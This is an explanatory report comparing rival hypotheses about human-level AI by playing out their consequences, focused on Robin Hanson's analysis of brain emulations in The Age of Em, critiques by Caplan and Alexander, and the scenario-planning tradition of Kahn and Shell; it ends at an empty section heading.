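# Comparing rival hypotheses about human-level AI by playing out their consequences

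## What does it mean to play out a hypothesis about human-level AI?

Human-level AI, which many researchers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all the mental work people are paid to do, at least as well and as cheaply as they do it. Most public argument is about when it will arrive, but people also disagree about what sort of thing it will be. Two people may both expect human-level AI in 2035 and still expect very different worlds, because one pictures software copies of human brains and the other pictures an enormous collection of business programs that has grown to cover every office job. Unlike the business programs, the copied brains would have friends, ambitions and opinions about their employer.

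To play out a hypothesis about human-level AI, an analyst assumes it is true and works out what economy and society would follow. The analyst can then do the same for rival hypotheses and compare the results without first deciding which hypothesis is right. The economist Robin Hanson worked out the consequences of copied brains in his book *The Age of Em* (2016). He also proposed a similar analysis for ordinary software so that he could compare the two.

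### Milestones, hypotheses, scenarios and forecasts

Some of the disagreement about AI is only about words. An example comes from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and the researchers then checked and revised. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. These forecasts are old by now, but they put 69 years between two milestones that sound nearly alike. Definitions don't explain all the disagreement, though. Sarma and colleagues add that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk.

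Two people can agree on the year transformative AI will arrive but have different kinds of system in mind, and their agreement can hide this difference. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* defines "transformative AI" as software with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution had, and deliberately assumes no particular design. In theory, a handful of narrow systems could qualify.

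The definition of human-level AI above also leaves the design open, but unlike the one in the RAND review, it includes a clause about cost. That clause matters for every economic consequence. A machine that did an accountant's work at ten times an accountant's salary would be a major scientific achievement, but it wouldn't replace accountants.

From here on, a *hypothesis* is a claim about how human-level AI would be built and would work, specific enough that consequences follow from it. For example, "The first cheap human-level AI will be a copied human brain" is a hypothesis because it implies that the AI workers will remember a childhood, while "AI will change everything" is too vague. A *scenario* describes in detail what would happen if a stated hypothesis and some stated background assumptions were true. A *forecast* is a claim about what will actually happen, with or without a probability.

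A small example shows how much the last two differ. Let H be the hypothesis that a program can do everything a payroll clerk does, and that anyone can run a copy of it for 2 dollars an hour. Assume also that employers compete, that hardware is plentiful and that no law limits the copies. An employer who can get the work done for 2 dollars an hour won't pay a human clerk 20, so clerks who want to keep doing the same work must accept something near 2. The conclusion is conditional on H: if H is true, then wages fall. Someone who says "wages will fall" is making a forecast, and also needs reasons to think that H will come true and that the other assumptions will hold when it does.

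The arithmetic makes the same point. Suppose an economist gives H a 20% chance, thinks a fall in clerks' wages 90% likely if H holds, and thinks it 30% likely if H does not hold. Her forecast is then

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42

so she can defend the conditional with great confidence and still bet against a fall. An opponent can attack the 20% or the 90%, and these are different arguments, the one mostly about engineering and the other mostly about economics. With more hypotheses the sum just gets longer, one term for each, provided that the hypotheses exclude one another and leave no case out. Playing out a hypothesis is work on the 90%, repeated for many outcomes besides wages.

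*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), a paper on generating scenarios by computer, collects the planning literature's usual tests for a good scenario. The events must be possible, though they needn't be likely. The parts must fit together, and the whole must bear on the decision at hand and challenge what the audience already expects. The scenarios in a set should also differ in structure, rather than just vary one base case. A set of AI scenarios that differ only in the arrival date does badly on this last test, because they all describe the same machine.

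### The four hypotheses

Four hypotheses cover most of what people have in mind when they expect human-level AI. The names below are not standard terms. Hanson distinguished three kinds of machine in 2015, and the trained model is an addition to his list. Five questions separate the hypotheses: whether anyone can copy the machine, whether unfinished versions are useful, how lumpy progress is, how human-like the result is, and who can build it. *Lumpiness* is the share of total progress that comes in a few large steps instead of many small ones. Some answers follow from the hypothesis itself, and others are only its most natural reading.

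On the *emulation hypothesis*, the first cheap human-level AI consists of whole brain emulations, or *ems*, which are computer models of particular people's brains that behave as those people would. Engineers would scan a brain in fine detail, model how each kind of brain cell handles signals, and run the full model on a large computer. They would need to understand the brain's parts, but not how it thinks. An em is a file, so anyone who has the file can copy it, including the em's skills and memories. A model of most of a brain, or of a whole brain slightly wrong, couldn't do anyone's job. Hanson makes this point in *AI As Software Broad Analysis*, the George Mason University research proposal that contains his list of machines, and infers that the change to an em economy would be especially jerky. Scanning and computing may well improve smoothly for decades, but ems become useful all at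 once, at the end. An em is about as human as a machine can be. The hypothesis leaves open who can build one, but the first probably takes an expensive project, after which anyone with a scan and enough hardware can run more.

On the *accumulated-software hypothesis*, people eventually reach human-level AI by writing software for long enough. Programmers keep adding tools for particular tasks until the tools cover nearly all mental work. Hanson makes this more precise by assuming that the costs and values of future tools will be distributed much as they have been for software so far. Copying a finished program costs almost nothing, but adapting it to a new workplace can cost a lot, and Hanson lists such adaptation among the costs he wants to model. Firms pay for partial versions because they are already useful, and Hanson expected this to make the transition easier to forecast than the one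 to ems. Lumpiness is low. The resulting software doesn't have to resemble a person; a tax program, for example, is structured around the tax code. Since thousands of firms can contribute pieces, it would be surprising if one of them ended up owning everything.

The *single-breakthrough hypothesis* is that one or a few insights let one team's system quickly outperform all others at most mental tasks. Hanson's proposal mentions it only as "a more dramatic breakthrough in mind design architecture", because he did not plan to analyse it. The team can copy its system easily, but nobody else can until the insight or the code leaks. Systems built before the insight do little of value, so the market gives outsiders hardly any warning. Lumpiness is about as high as possible. It is unclear how human-like the system would be, since its designers could have borrowed from psychology or ignored it, and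 the hypothesis gives no reason to expect human wants. The builder could be quite small, since the scarce ingredient is an idea.

Under the *trained-model hypothesis*, human-level AI is a general neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values called weights. An automatic procedure tunes the weights on huge amounts of data. Copying a trained network costs little, so one network can do many jobs in many places at once. The chatbots and coding assistants of the 2020s are networks of this kind, though it doesn't follow that the first human-level AI will be one. Developers sell weaker versions long before anyone reaches the human level. Progress is moderately lumpy, since developers release a series of models, each a step better than the last, and people dispute whether some later step will be much bigger. A network that learned from human writing talks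 rather like a human, though it has no childhood and no body. Training costs so much that few organisations can pay for it, but many more can run a copy if a developer publishes the weights. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, treats the publication of very powerful models' weights as an open question, and its AI scenarios differ on it.

In practice, these hypotheses may overlap. A trained model that uses thousands of older programs for arithmetic and record-keeping is partly accumulated software. A breakthrough could be a much better way of training models, found inside a company that trains them. The hypotheses could also come true in sequence. Trained models might do the neuroscience that makes ems possible, and the ems would then arrive in an economy that machines already run. The emulation hypothesis includes the word "first" because many of its consequences would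 not follow if ems came second.

An analyst who has worked out a scenario for each hypothesis needs common measures to compare them, such as wages or the economy's *doubling time*, which is how long it takes to double in size. The comparison can reveal *diagnostic evidence*, meaning an observation much more likely under one hypothesis than under another. Strong sales of half-competent machines would be an example, because the emulation and single-breakthrough hypotheses give little reason to expect them, unlike the other two. The comparison can also identify a *robust action*, one that does acceptably well under every hypothesis the planner takes seriously.

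### Hanson's four distinctions

Hanson addressed his May 2015 proposal to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds work on the risks of powerful technologies. His argument for studying scenarios was economic. Everybody would like safeguards that work for any kind of AI, but these can be expensive, so it is worth learning more about the contexts in which particular problems would arise. He then divided this learning in four ways.

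An analyst can study the paths that lead to human-level AI or the consequences after it arrives. The two subjects require different knowledge. For example, an analyst who has no idea how long brain scanning will take to develop can still reason about housing in a city of ems (brain emulations).

Scenarios can be *unipolar*, where a single actor or tight coalition dominates, or *multipolar*, where many independent actors shape what happens. Economics mostly describes how many competing parties behave, and Hanson listed his sixteen years as an economics professor among his qualifications for work on multipolar scenarios.

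Then there is the type of AI that first reaches the human level, with emulations, accumulated software and a breakthrough as his three examples.

Finally, analysis can be *positive*, predicting what will happen, or *normative*, recommending what to do. "Employers will replace clerks with copies" is a positive claim, and "governments should limit copying" is a normative one. Older literature on the future uses "normative" differently. In the Hudson Institute's *Choosing a Perspective on the Future*, a normative approach means starting from a future state that people want to reach or avoid and looking for events that might lead to it. The opposite approach is to extrapolate from present tendencies.

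Hanson's distinctions are independent of one another, so they yield 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 24 kinds of study. *The Age of Em* is one of these, a positive analysis of the consequences of emulations in a multipolar world. For the new project he changed the type of AI and kept the analysis multipolar and mostly positive, though he meant to say more about the transition this time. This design suits a comparison, because if little else changes, most of the difference between the two results must come from the type of AI. The distinctions also reveal a problem with the single-breakthrough hypothesis, which combines a type of AI with a distribution of power, though the first doesn't guarantee the second. For example, if three rivals copy an insight within a month, the breakthrough leads to a multipolar world.

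Hanson had worked on the em book mostly in words, applying as many simple, standard tools from different academic fields as he could make relevant. He thought formal models were slower and narrower, and that it was more urgent to check that nobody had overlooked something basic. For software, he planned to spend a year collecting existing models of what programs cost and how productive programmers are. He would then describe near-human AI in the terms of those models, derive consequences, and compare them with the em analysis and any others available.

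The grant-maker Open Philanthropy funded the project with a total of $277,435, starting in June 2016. Hanson wrote in *AI As Software Grant* that he had never before had support for his work on the future, including the years he spent on the em book. According to Open Philanthropy's *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios* (2016), its staff did not necessarily think the software scenario was the most likely one, and their main worry was that it might later look very unlikely in a way they could have foreseen. They judged the risk worth taking because they saw value in having many scenarios analysed, and because others might apply the method to other scenarios. The worry is fair, because even a flawless derivation from a hypothesis with no chance of being true helps nobody prepare unless parts of it also apply to other hypotheses.

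### Kahn at RAND and Wack at Shell

Planners were writing several futures side by side long before anyone did so for AI. Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, traces the practice to Herman Kahn and his colleagues at RAND in the 1950s. By writing out alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union, Kahn persuaded the US Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to many different outcomes, some much better than others.

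*The Use of Scenarios*, from the Hudson Institute, which Kahn founded in the 1960s, describes a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to some situation. Writing one helps the analyst find the points where a critical choice changes the course of events. It also forces the analyst to deal with details that are easy to avoid in abstract discussion, and it supplies artificial case histories where real ones are scarce. This last use applies particularly well to AI, since there is no past arrival of human-level AI to study. TheSAME text stresses that scenarios are not predictive devices and concedes that they may not help with possibilities they leave out.

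Pierre Wack, a planner at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, knew Kahn's approach but came to want something different from it. His first attempt, in France, combined two uncertainties (much or little natural gas, a liberalised or an unchanged oil regime) to get four scenarios. Wack (1985) admits in *Scenarios* that this yielded only obvious and conflicting advice. He later dismissed all scenarios that put numbers on a known uncertainty, such as oil at 20 or 40 dollars a barrel, as no help to decision-makers. AI scenarios that vary only the arrival date look very much like these.

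In September 1972 his team prepared two families of scenarios for Shell's top management. In the A family the supply of oil broke down around 1975, and the three versions differed in whether private enterprise, governments or nobody dealt with it. In the B family there was enough energy. The team did not believe in B, but wrote it to show managers what business as usual would require. One version became known as the three-miracles scenario because it depended on three unlikely conditions. Explorers had to make very large finds in every oil province at once, when Shell's own staff put the chance at 30% for each province taken singly. Producing countries had to be willing to drain their reserves for the benefit of their customers. No war or accident could call for spare capacity, because there would be none. In 1973 the team added two "phantom" scenarios, which delayed the crisis by five and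 by fifteen years, to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too soon.

Kahn used several scenarios to widen the range of futures people considered, while Wack used them mainly to break down his managers' existing view of the world. Millett also notes that Kahn described sequences of events, whereas Wack described alternative end states regardless of the steps that led there. *The Age of Em* is closer to Wack's approach because it is mostly about the world after the transition.

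Wack also gave a good illustration of deriving a consequence. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, we know that something extraordinary will happen at Rishikesh within two days, at Allahabad three or four days later, and at Benares two days after that. He called these predetermined elements, meaning events that have already happened but whose effects have not yet arrived. Someone who plays out an AI hypothesis looks for the same thing. If an employer can copy a skilled worker in an afternoon, some effects are predetermined, and others remain as uncertain as before.

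Accounts of how much this helped Shell differ, even between the company and Wack, its former planner. Shell (2013) recalls that its decision-makers were mentally prepared for the 1973 oil shock because they had already imagined it. Wack reports that in the months after the 1972 presentations, no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios. His account is more believable because he was in charge and is admitting partial failure. Prediction may be the wrong test anyway, since Harvard Business Review (2013) describes Shell's practice as never really about predicting the future.

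Neither Kahn nor Wack attached probabilities to scenarios. Millett, who has worked on more than a hundred scenario projects, thinks this is a drawback. Executives who are told that all scenarios deserve equal attention tend to focus on the ones they find most interesting, and probabilities would make them consider likely futures that they dislike. Both views are partly right about AI hypotheses. The derivation in the clerk example needed no probability for H, but an employer deciding whether to train more clerks needs at least a rough one.

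The Centre for Future Generations built its AI scenarios from nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI systems speed up AI research at least threefold, and whether one developer is at least a year ahead of the rest. These questions give 512 combinations of answers. The staff discarded the inconsistent, implausible and irrelevant ones and grouped the rest into roughly ten typical scenarios. None of the questions is about what kind of machine is involved. One concerns the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, so the Centre seems to take trained models for granted and to vary the capabilities, safeguards and politics around them, whereas Hanson varied the machine and kept the distribution of power fixed.

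### Wargames without players

"Wargaming" a hypothesis is a loose use of the word. In a real wargame, people play decision-makers and choose what to do. A RAND memorandum describes three such games, played by hand, about severe crises in Europe, in which the players could escalate as far as a limited war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kahn's scenarios, as Millett puts it, resembled wargames only in the imagination. Hanson's work has no players, so Hanson alone decides what the firms, workers and governments will do, mostly by asking what competition would push them to do.

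In this report, *scenario wargaming* means playing out a hypothesis step by step, on paper or with players. *Wargame* alone means an exercise with human players, which planners also run for AI. The distinction matters because players can do things that an author working alone would have to think of himself. For example, a person playing a finance minister may refuse the move that economic theory predicts, or make one that nobody in the room had thought of.

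## How did Robin Hanson work out a world of emulated brains?

Hanson published his first attempt at the emulation hypothesis in the futurist magazine *Extropy* in March 1994, 22 years before *The Age of Em*. The essay, whose main character is a contract lawyer, already contains the argument about wages that much of the book depends on.

### The contract lawyer of 1994

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) guessed that engineers might emulate a brain before they could design an intelligent program from scratch. Designing such a program might be one of the hardest problems engineers ever meet, in which case computers as powerful as a brain would exist well before anyone knew how to make them think. Hanson based this view on nine years of AI research and admitted that many AI researchers disagreed. A programmer who knows the language of an old program can move it to a new computer without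 understanding how the program works, and Hanson thought engineers could move a mind in the same way.

He then imagined an upload (his word at the time for an em) who practises contract law and doesn't care whether the world contains more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy. The original will keep her spouse, her paintings and her job, and the copy will start without them. She agrees if she expects the copy to have a life worth living, which means that the copy's fees must cover some minimum standard of living. If contract lawyers earn far more than that, the copy can borrow the money for her own computer and repay it from her fees, so nobody else needs to pay. The same reasoning applies to each further copy, until there are so many contract lawyers that their pay has fallen to her minimum.

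In Hanson's scenario, most uploads might refuse to copy themselves for low pay. But as long as some were willing, and there were too many of them to collude to keep pay high, wages would fall to the lowest that any of them would accept. A large share of contract lawyers would then be copies of the one person who accepted that wage. Investors would speed this up by lending to capable people who don't mind a hard life, since they would be the most likely to repay. Hanson did not expect uploads to end up as poor as possible, though. Those who copied themselves just for company would lose out in the long run, while the lineages that lasted would spend money only on things that made them more productive.

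Hanson wrote that his analysis would stop applying if engineers learned to merge copies, split off useful parts of minds, or build other human-level AI on equally cheap hardware. The upload era would then end, and he found it particularly hard to see past that point. In a footnote, he remarked that the computers of 1994 might already be powerful enough for a slow AI contract lawyer.

### What the book takes for granted

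In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expands this argument to book length. He assumes that ems are cheap to make, and adds a few assumptions about how they work and what kind of society they live in.

In a talk with the same title as his book *The Age of Em*, Hanson says an owner can only switch an em on or off, copy it, erase it, and run it faster or slower. Nobody can combine one em's musical talent with another's memories, because nobody understands how the model works inside. The book also allows a limited set of tweaks. Most of his method depends on the assumption that nobody can redesign an em, because it then still thinks like the person it came from and Hanson can apply what psychologists and economists know about people.

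Hanson also assumes that the cost of running an em is proportional to its speed, from about a millionth of human speed to a million times faster than a human. He further assumes that when ems arrive, other kinds of AI are less than halfway to the human level, which leaves plenty of work for ems. He based this on conversations with researchers who had spent at least 20 years in AI. He asked them how much of the distance to human abilities their field had covered in those 20 years, and they typically answered 5 to 10%. At that pace, covering the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. These conversations took place before the chatbots of the 2020s.

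The society in the book has competitive markets and little regulation, because Hanson wants to describe what is likely to happen if nobody makes a special effort to avoid it. He explains this in a passage quoted on the economics site Econlib by his colleague, the economist Bryan Caplan. Hanson focuses on the world after the transition because people who have got used to new arrangements are easier to predict. The book therefore contains little about the years of upheaval, which are presumably the ones governments would most like to know about.

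Hanson applies standard results from one field after another and moves on whenever the analysis gets complicated. Anders Sandberg, who writes about the ethics of brain emulation, quotes Hanson's rule for difficult choices in *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*. If one option is clearly the most likely, Hanson picks it, and if several seem about equally likely, he tends to pick one that is easy to analyse. All the choices must then be consistent with each other.

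Much of the book's strange detail comes from this last requirement. A kilo-em, for example, is an em that runs at 1,000 times human speed. If a person takes a tenth of a second to react, a kilo-em takes a ten-thousandth of a second, during which light travels 30 kilometres. For two kilo-ems to talk in virtual reality without an annoying delay, a signal must make the round trip in that time, so they can be at most 15 kilometres apart, which is the limit Hanson gives. Ems who work together therefore crowd into dense cities. Dense hardware gets hot, so cooling pipes take up about half the city's volume. This reasoning uses only one fact about minds, which is how quickly a human reacts.

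### Why em wages fall to the cost of hardware

In an invented example, a human accountant earns $60,000 a year, and an em who can do the same work needs $5,000 a year of hardware, power and cooling. An employer who hires the em for $40,000 saves $20,000, and the em has $35,000 more than she needs to keep running. But a copy of her could do the job just as well for $30,000 and still have $25,000 to spare. Another copy, or a rival em, will take $20,000. The bidding can continue until the wage is near $5,000, below which it wouldn't cover the em's hardware, power and cooling.

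The payroll clerk in the previous section also lost her wage to a cheap competitor, but hers was a program, which couldn't refuse the job. An em is a person and might refuse, so Hanson needed the contract lawyer's reasoning, which shows that a few willing ems are enough.

Today, a shortage of accountants raises their pay, because a new accountant takes decades to raise and train. If demand for em accountants doubles, employers rent twice as many computers and the wage stays the same. Hanson estimates that once ems from 1,000 different humans compete for jobs, with about 1,000 useful tweaks available, almost all wages will be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. With the numbers above, that means at most about $20,000. A human accountant who has to buy food and rent a flat would struggle to live on that, and couldn't live on $5,000.

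Skill also stops earning a premium if a brilliant em costs no more to copy than a mediocre one, because brilliant ems are then no scarcer than any others. In a passage Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson concludes that an em economy would employ more lawyers and fewer janitors than ours, because lawyers would no longer be more expensive.

Workers as a group can earn a large share of income even when each worker's wage is low. If 2,000 ems at $5,000 replace 100 human accountants at $60,000, the total wage bill rises from $6 million to $10 million. Hanson expects the fraction of world income that goes to wages to increase. His ems are poor, but a beautiful virtual house costs almost nothing, and they don't experience hunger or disease. They do lack free time, and he guesses that they might work 12 hours of each day they experience.

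The derivation fails if ems or governments can restrict copying. Hanson thinks this would take strong global coordination and a great deal of surveillance, because if only one country banned copying, employers elsewhere would keep doing it. He considers such coordination possible but difficult, and leaves it out of the scenario.

### Why the economy might double every month

The world economy now doubles about every 15 years. In his talk, Hanson says it doesn't grow faster because production needs both machines and workers. Factories can make machines quickly, but a second lathe is of little use without a second machinist, so most growth has to come from better machines. If factories could make the machinists too, the economy could grow as fast as factories can produce more of everything, including more factories.

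Economists can put this argument into a formal growth model, but Hanson's number comes from rougher estimates. He estimates that, with today's technology, factories and machine shops take one to three months to produce machines equal in quantity, quality, variety and value to the ones they contain. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, quotes this passage in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*. Another example is a 3D printer that can print about half of its own parts in three days. If the other half took equally long, the printer could reproduce itself in about a week. If the other half took ten times as long, it would need about five weeks (3 + 30 = 33 days).

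Hanson's other estimate comes from economic history. According to the rounded figures in his talk, the economy doubled every 250,000 years among foragers, every 1,000 years among farmers, and every 15 years under industry. Growth sped up by a factor of 250 with farming and about 67 with industry. Another speedup in that range would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. In the book he gets one week to one month, so his figures there must have been slightly different. He uses one month for the rest of the analysis.

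Twelve doublings make the economy 4,096 times larger in a year, so any investment that takes a year to pay off has to compete with a 4,096-fold return. This is why Hanson's ems have little interest in going to Mars. The speed of ems explains very little of the growth, and Hanson lists the contrary belief as a myth. Since cost is proportional to speed, one em at 1,000 times human speed costs about as much as 1,000 ems at normal speed, and does about as much work.

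In a ten-point critique on Econlib, Caplan calls monthly doubling of the economy the book's "single craziest claim". He argues that factories need land, permits and ore, and that zoning laws alone could hold them up. If ems are bad at any crucial task, humans will have to do it at human speed. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that the same argument could have been used to rule out the jumps to farming and industry. Obstacles delayed both, but people overcame them. He says the book is about what happens after that, and that a city or nation has good reason to remove its obstacles if doing so might let it dominate the world. In his rejoinder on Econlib (2016), Caplan answered that an economy doubling every month has to overcome an accelerating series of bottlenecks. Even if ems exist, he thinks one in a million is a generous probability for monthly doubling,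 and he predicts that at least 95% of empirical growth economists would agree with him.

The printer example supports Caplan, because the time a printer takes to reproduce itself depends mainly on its slowest parts. Monthly doubling therefore requires everything without a substitute to double monthly, including mines and power stations. But odds of one in a million are hard to defend too. After thousands of years of farming, a careful observer would have thought it very unlikely that an economy could double in 15 years. Hanson extrapolates from only two jumps, which is too few for a precise estimate but enough that near-certainty seems rash. The argument that growth would speed up a lot is much stronger than the argument for monthly doubling in particular. Caplan rejects both, and would be amazed if ems even doubled the present growth rate.

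### Short-lived copies, clans and speeds

Hanson calls a copy of an em that starts work fresh and then ends or retires within the day a *spur*, and he expects spurs to do most of the work. An ordinary em who works 8 hours out of 24 uses three hours of hardware for each hour of work, and one who works 12 hours uses two. A spur does almost nothing but work, which is presumably why Hanson says spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three. Whatever a spur learns disappears with it, so spurs are best at short, self-contained tasks.

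In his talk, Hanson describes an em plumber who remembers 20 years of working two hours a day and thinks he has had a very easy life. Every morning someone makes 1,000 copies of him. Each copy does one two-hour job, and only one continues to the next day. Together the copies work 2,000 hours, and the one that continues rests for 22, so they spend about 99% of their running time working.

Hanson tries to avoid the question of whether the other 999 plumbers have died. He compares a spur with someone who takes a drug at a party and knows he will not remember the evening. Near the end of the party, this person could think that he is about to die, or that he will forget a few hours. Hanson predicts that ems will take the second view, because those who are horrified by ending won't volunteer for spur work and employers will copy the ones who aren't. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*,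 a review in Reason, responds "Really?" to a similar remark in the book, that deleting a copy a few hours old is a rather small loss.

Colleagues also get annoyed with someone who never remembers what they told him, so Hanson expects employers to copy whole teams at once and end or retire them together. Copies can solve problems of trust too. If a president wants to start a war for secret reasons, a doubtful citizen can send a copy of himself into a sealed safe with a copy of the president. The copies discuss the secrets, and the only output from the safe is one bit indicating whether the citizen's copy was persuaded.

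If employers can have unlimited copies of the best accountant, few will want the second best. Hanson therefore expects most wages to go to about 1,000 *clans*, each consisting of all the copies of one human. Members of a clan know each other better than identical twins do, and he thinks they would trust each other enough to share finances, legal liability and political representation. He predicts that ems will tend to be smart, conscientious, married and religious, based on how very productive people differ from others today. He also expects most ems to be at a peak age for work, which he puts at 50 or more years of experienced life.

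Speed also divides ems. Managers run fast because this lets them coordinate more people, and faster ems have higher status. Since ems that run at very different speeds can hardly hold a conversation, they settle into a few standard speeds about a factor of eight apart. Travel also feels longer to fast ems. Alexander notes that a kilo-em would experience 40 days on a one-hour hypersonic flight from New York to Los Angeles.

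These results depend on one another. Hanson thinks minds become inflexible with age, as old software does, and in his talk he gives ems a career of perhaps a century. His typical working em is a kilo-em, which runs at 1,000 times human speed and lives through that century in about five weeks, while the economy doubles about once. An em at 100 times human speed takes a year, during which the economy doubles twelve times and the em's job probably vanishes. If the economy doubled every ten years instead, much slower ems could finish their careers before their jobs changed.

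Retirement is cheap because a retired em can slow down. In Alexander's example, an em costs $100 a year to run at human speed and has saved $10. At a thousandth of that speed she costs 10 cents a year, which her savings earn at 1% interest. Interest would surely be much higher in an economy that doubles monthly, so she could retire on even less. She would experience about one week every 20 years, and someone could bomb the data centre in the meantime.

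### How likely Hanson thought all this was

In a passage that Sandberg quotes, Hanson puts the chance that everything happens exactly as he describes at "much less than one in a thousand". If the key assumptions hold, he expects his analysis to be a useful guide to at least 30% of future situations. Sources differ on the figure without that condition. Sandberg and Alexander both quote "at least 10%", but in a later post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson quotes his own book as saying 5%.

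The difference may come from the editions. The hardback appeared in June 2016 and a revised paperback, with 18% more text, in June 2018. Alexander reviewed the book in 2016, so the 10% must come from the first edition. Hanson doesn't name the edition he quotes, but he could well have lowered the number for the paperback. That would halve the implied chance that his assumptions hold. If the analysis is useless unless they do, 10% overall and 30% conditional imply a one-in-three chance, and 5% overall implies one in six. These chances are only rough, because all the figures are lower bounds.

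A scenario can be useful even if it has less than one chance in a thousand of being entirely right. Suppose it contains 20 independent claims, each with a 70% chance of being true. The chance that all 20 are true is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008, but on average 14 of them will be, so someone who prepares for the scenario can expect to be right about most of it.

Sandberg warns that readers find a story more convincing with each added detail, even though each detail makes it less likely to be true. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. Planners who write several scenarios at once can say that no single one is meant to be believed, but Hanson has only one. Alexander, too, finds the level of detail odd, given how uncertain Hanson says he is. The book has two pages, for example, on how people in the far future might swear. Hanson argues, in a defence Alexander quotes, that detail stops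 people from thinking about the future too abstractly. He wants the scenario to sound more like a history textbook or a business casebook than like science fiction.

Alexander makes a more serious complaint about Hanson's assumption that competition favours efficient institutions. Hanson often uses this assumption to predict that ems will adopt some institution, such as prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. Hanson has spent decades promoting these markets, and they may be efficient. But competition between firms and governments has so far not made them common, so the em economy would have to be much more competitive than ours for this prediction to come true.

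### Would other AI get there first?

Alexander accepts most of what Hanson says about a world of ems but doubts that it will come about. In his review he accuses Hanson of using two standards of evidence. AI researchers in published surveys generally expected human-level AI in less than 50 years, but Hanson set those surveys aside in favour of his informal conversations. He expected brain emulation in roughly a century, citing a few enthusiastic futurists, and as far as Alexander could tell he had not asked a single neuroscientist. Hanson also argued that more money for AI research would bring much less than proportionate progress, citing a study of government funding for agricultural research.

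Alexander adds that, historically, engineers have usually built a machine that does a job before understanding how an animal does it. Cars don't have muscles, and the Wright brothers' aeroplane didn't flap its wings. Attempts to emulate even a nematode, a tiny worm with very few neurons, had mostly failed by 2016, long after AI programs began beating chess grandmasters.

In Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson answers that he claims more expertise on what would happen if cheap ems were the next great change than on whether they will be. When another reviewer, Calum Chace, called it dogmatic to expect ems before other AI, Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *Chace on Age of Em* that expecting the reverse is no less dogmatic. That is fair, but it doesn't explain why surveys of AI researchers should count for less than articles by a few futurists.

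Hanson gave a fuller answer in the later post on Overcoming Bias, where he also raised his unconditional estimate to 80%. He argued that other software has one great advantage over human brains: its hardware keeps improving. Ems would run on the same hardware, so they would lack this disadvantage and could take back many jobs that humans had lost to computers. Mental work is also so varied that a single technology is unlikely to win all of it quickly, just as people still walk although they have cars. He thought the book would still be relevant even if ems earned only 10% of world income soon after they appeared.

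This is a reasonable account of what ems would do once they existed, but someone has to create them first. In the 1994 essay, Hanson argued that uploads would be productive workers in a world without human-level AI, so investors would pay for them. If other machines already did most office work at a low price, investors would have much less reason to fund the brain scans.

### Would ems still behave like people?

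Caplan and Alexander both think Hanson's ems are too human, for different reasons. Alexander expects employers to alter them. Drugs can already improve concentration and suppress sexual desire. An em has no body to suffer side effects and can restart from a backup if something goes wrong. Employers might even control the parts of the brain that produce pleasure, so that ems only ever want to do their task.

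Hanson replies that Alexander underestimates how useful ordinary human habits are. Workers who take breaks get more done, and this doesn't seem to depend much on their motivation. People whose minds wander notice problems and opportunities they would otherwise miss, and people who build good relationships often do better than those who only finish their tasks. He adds that Alexander, who has a demanding job as a psychiatrist and writes long essays in his spare time, is the kind of person employers in an em economy would want to copy unchanged. His argument works well for jobs that involve judgement and cooperation, but it is weaker for a spur that exists for only an hour to check invoices.

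Caplan thinks employers could copy only the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life, and wouldn't need to alter anyone. In his summary on Econlib, he concludes that ems would differ only modestly from other AI, and that it is silly to discuss their love lives or religion. If he is right, there is much less reason to analyse ems separately. According to *My Questions For Bryan* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson asked Caplan to rate the book against standard academic theory, and Caplan answered that at least 90% of the details were wrong if employers copied such people and treated them as slaves.

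Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages of the book, and described the result in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* on Overcoming Bias. Caplan judged 23 quotations and lowered his estimate of how much of the book was wrong to 80%. Hanson set aside four judgements, two as misreadings, and counted 12 disagreements among the remaining 19, or 63%. Half of the 12 came from Caplan's belief that ems would be like robots. Hanson calculated that without that belief, Caplan would find only 31% wrong. Five pages are a tiny sample and each man was scoring his own side of the argument, but the recount shows where they disagree. Most of the other objections concern separate matters, such as computer security and the size of cities.

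Hanson says the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots, and that research on motivation finds threats of pain useful only for the most routine physical work. Caplan replies on Econlib that this research is about workers who are free to quit. He points to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not quit, feared execution, and quickly built a bomb. He argues that slave owners in the past often used rewards as well because they didn't know what each slave could do, so relying on punishment would have meant setting some quotas too high and punishing people pointlessly. In his view, an em's owner would know exactly how much to demand by looking at what thousands of other copies had achieved.

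Hanson read up on the economics of slavery and, according to Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, still found no support for the claim that all ems would be slaves. He argues that widespread slavery is unlikely because it would hardly be profitable. If a free em earns $6,000 a year and her hardware costs $5,000, an owner who pays her nothing gains only $1,000. This removes the motive of saving on wages, but not the one Caplan cares about, which is to make people work harder than they would choose to. No existing research covers skilled workers who can't quit and whose employer has thousands of copies to compare them with, so the question remains open.

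### What happens to everyone else

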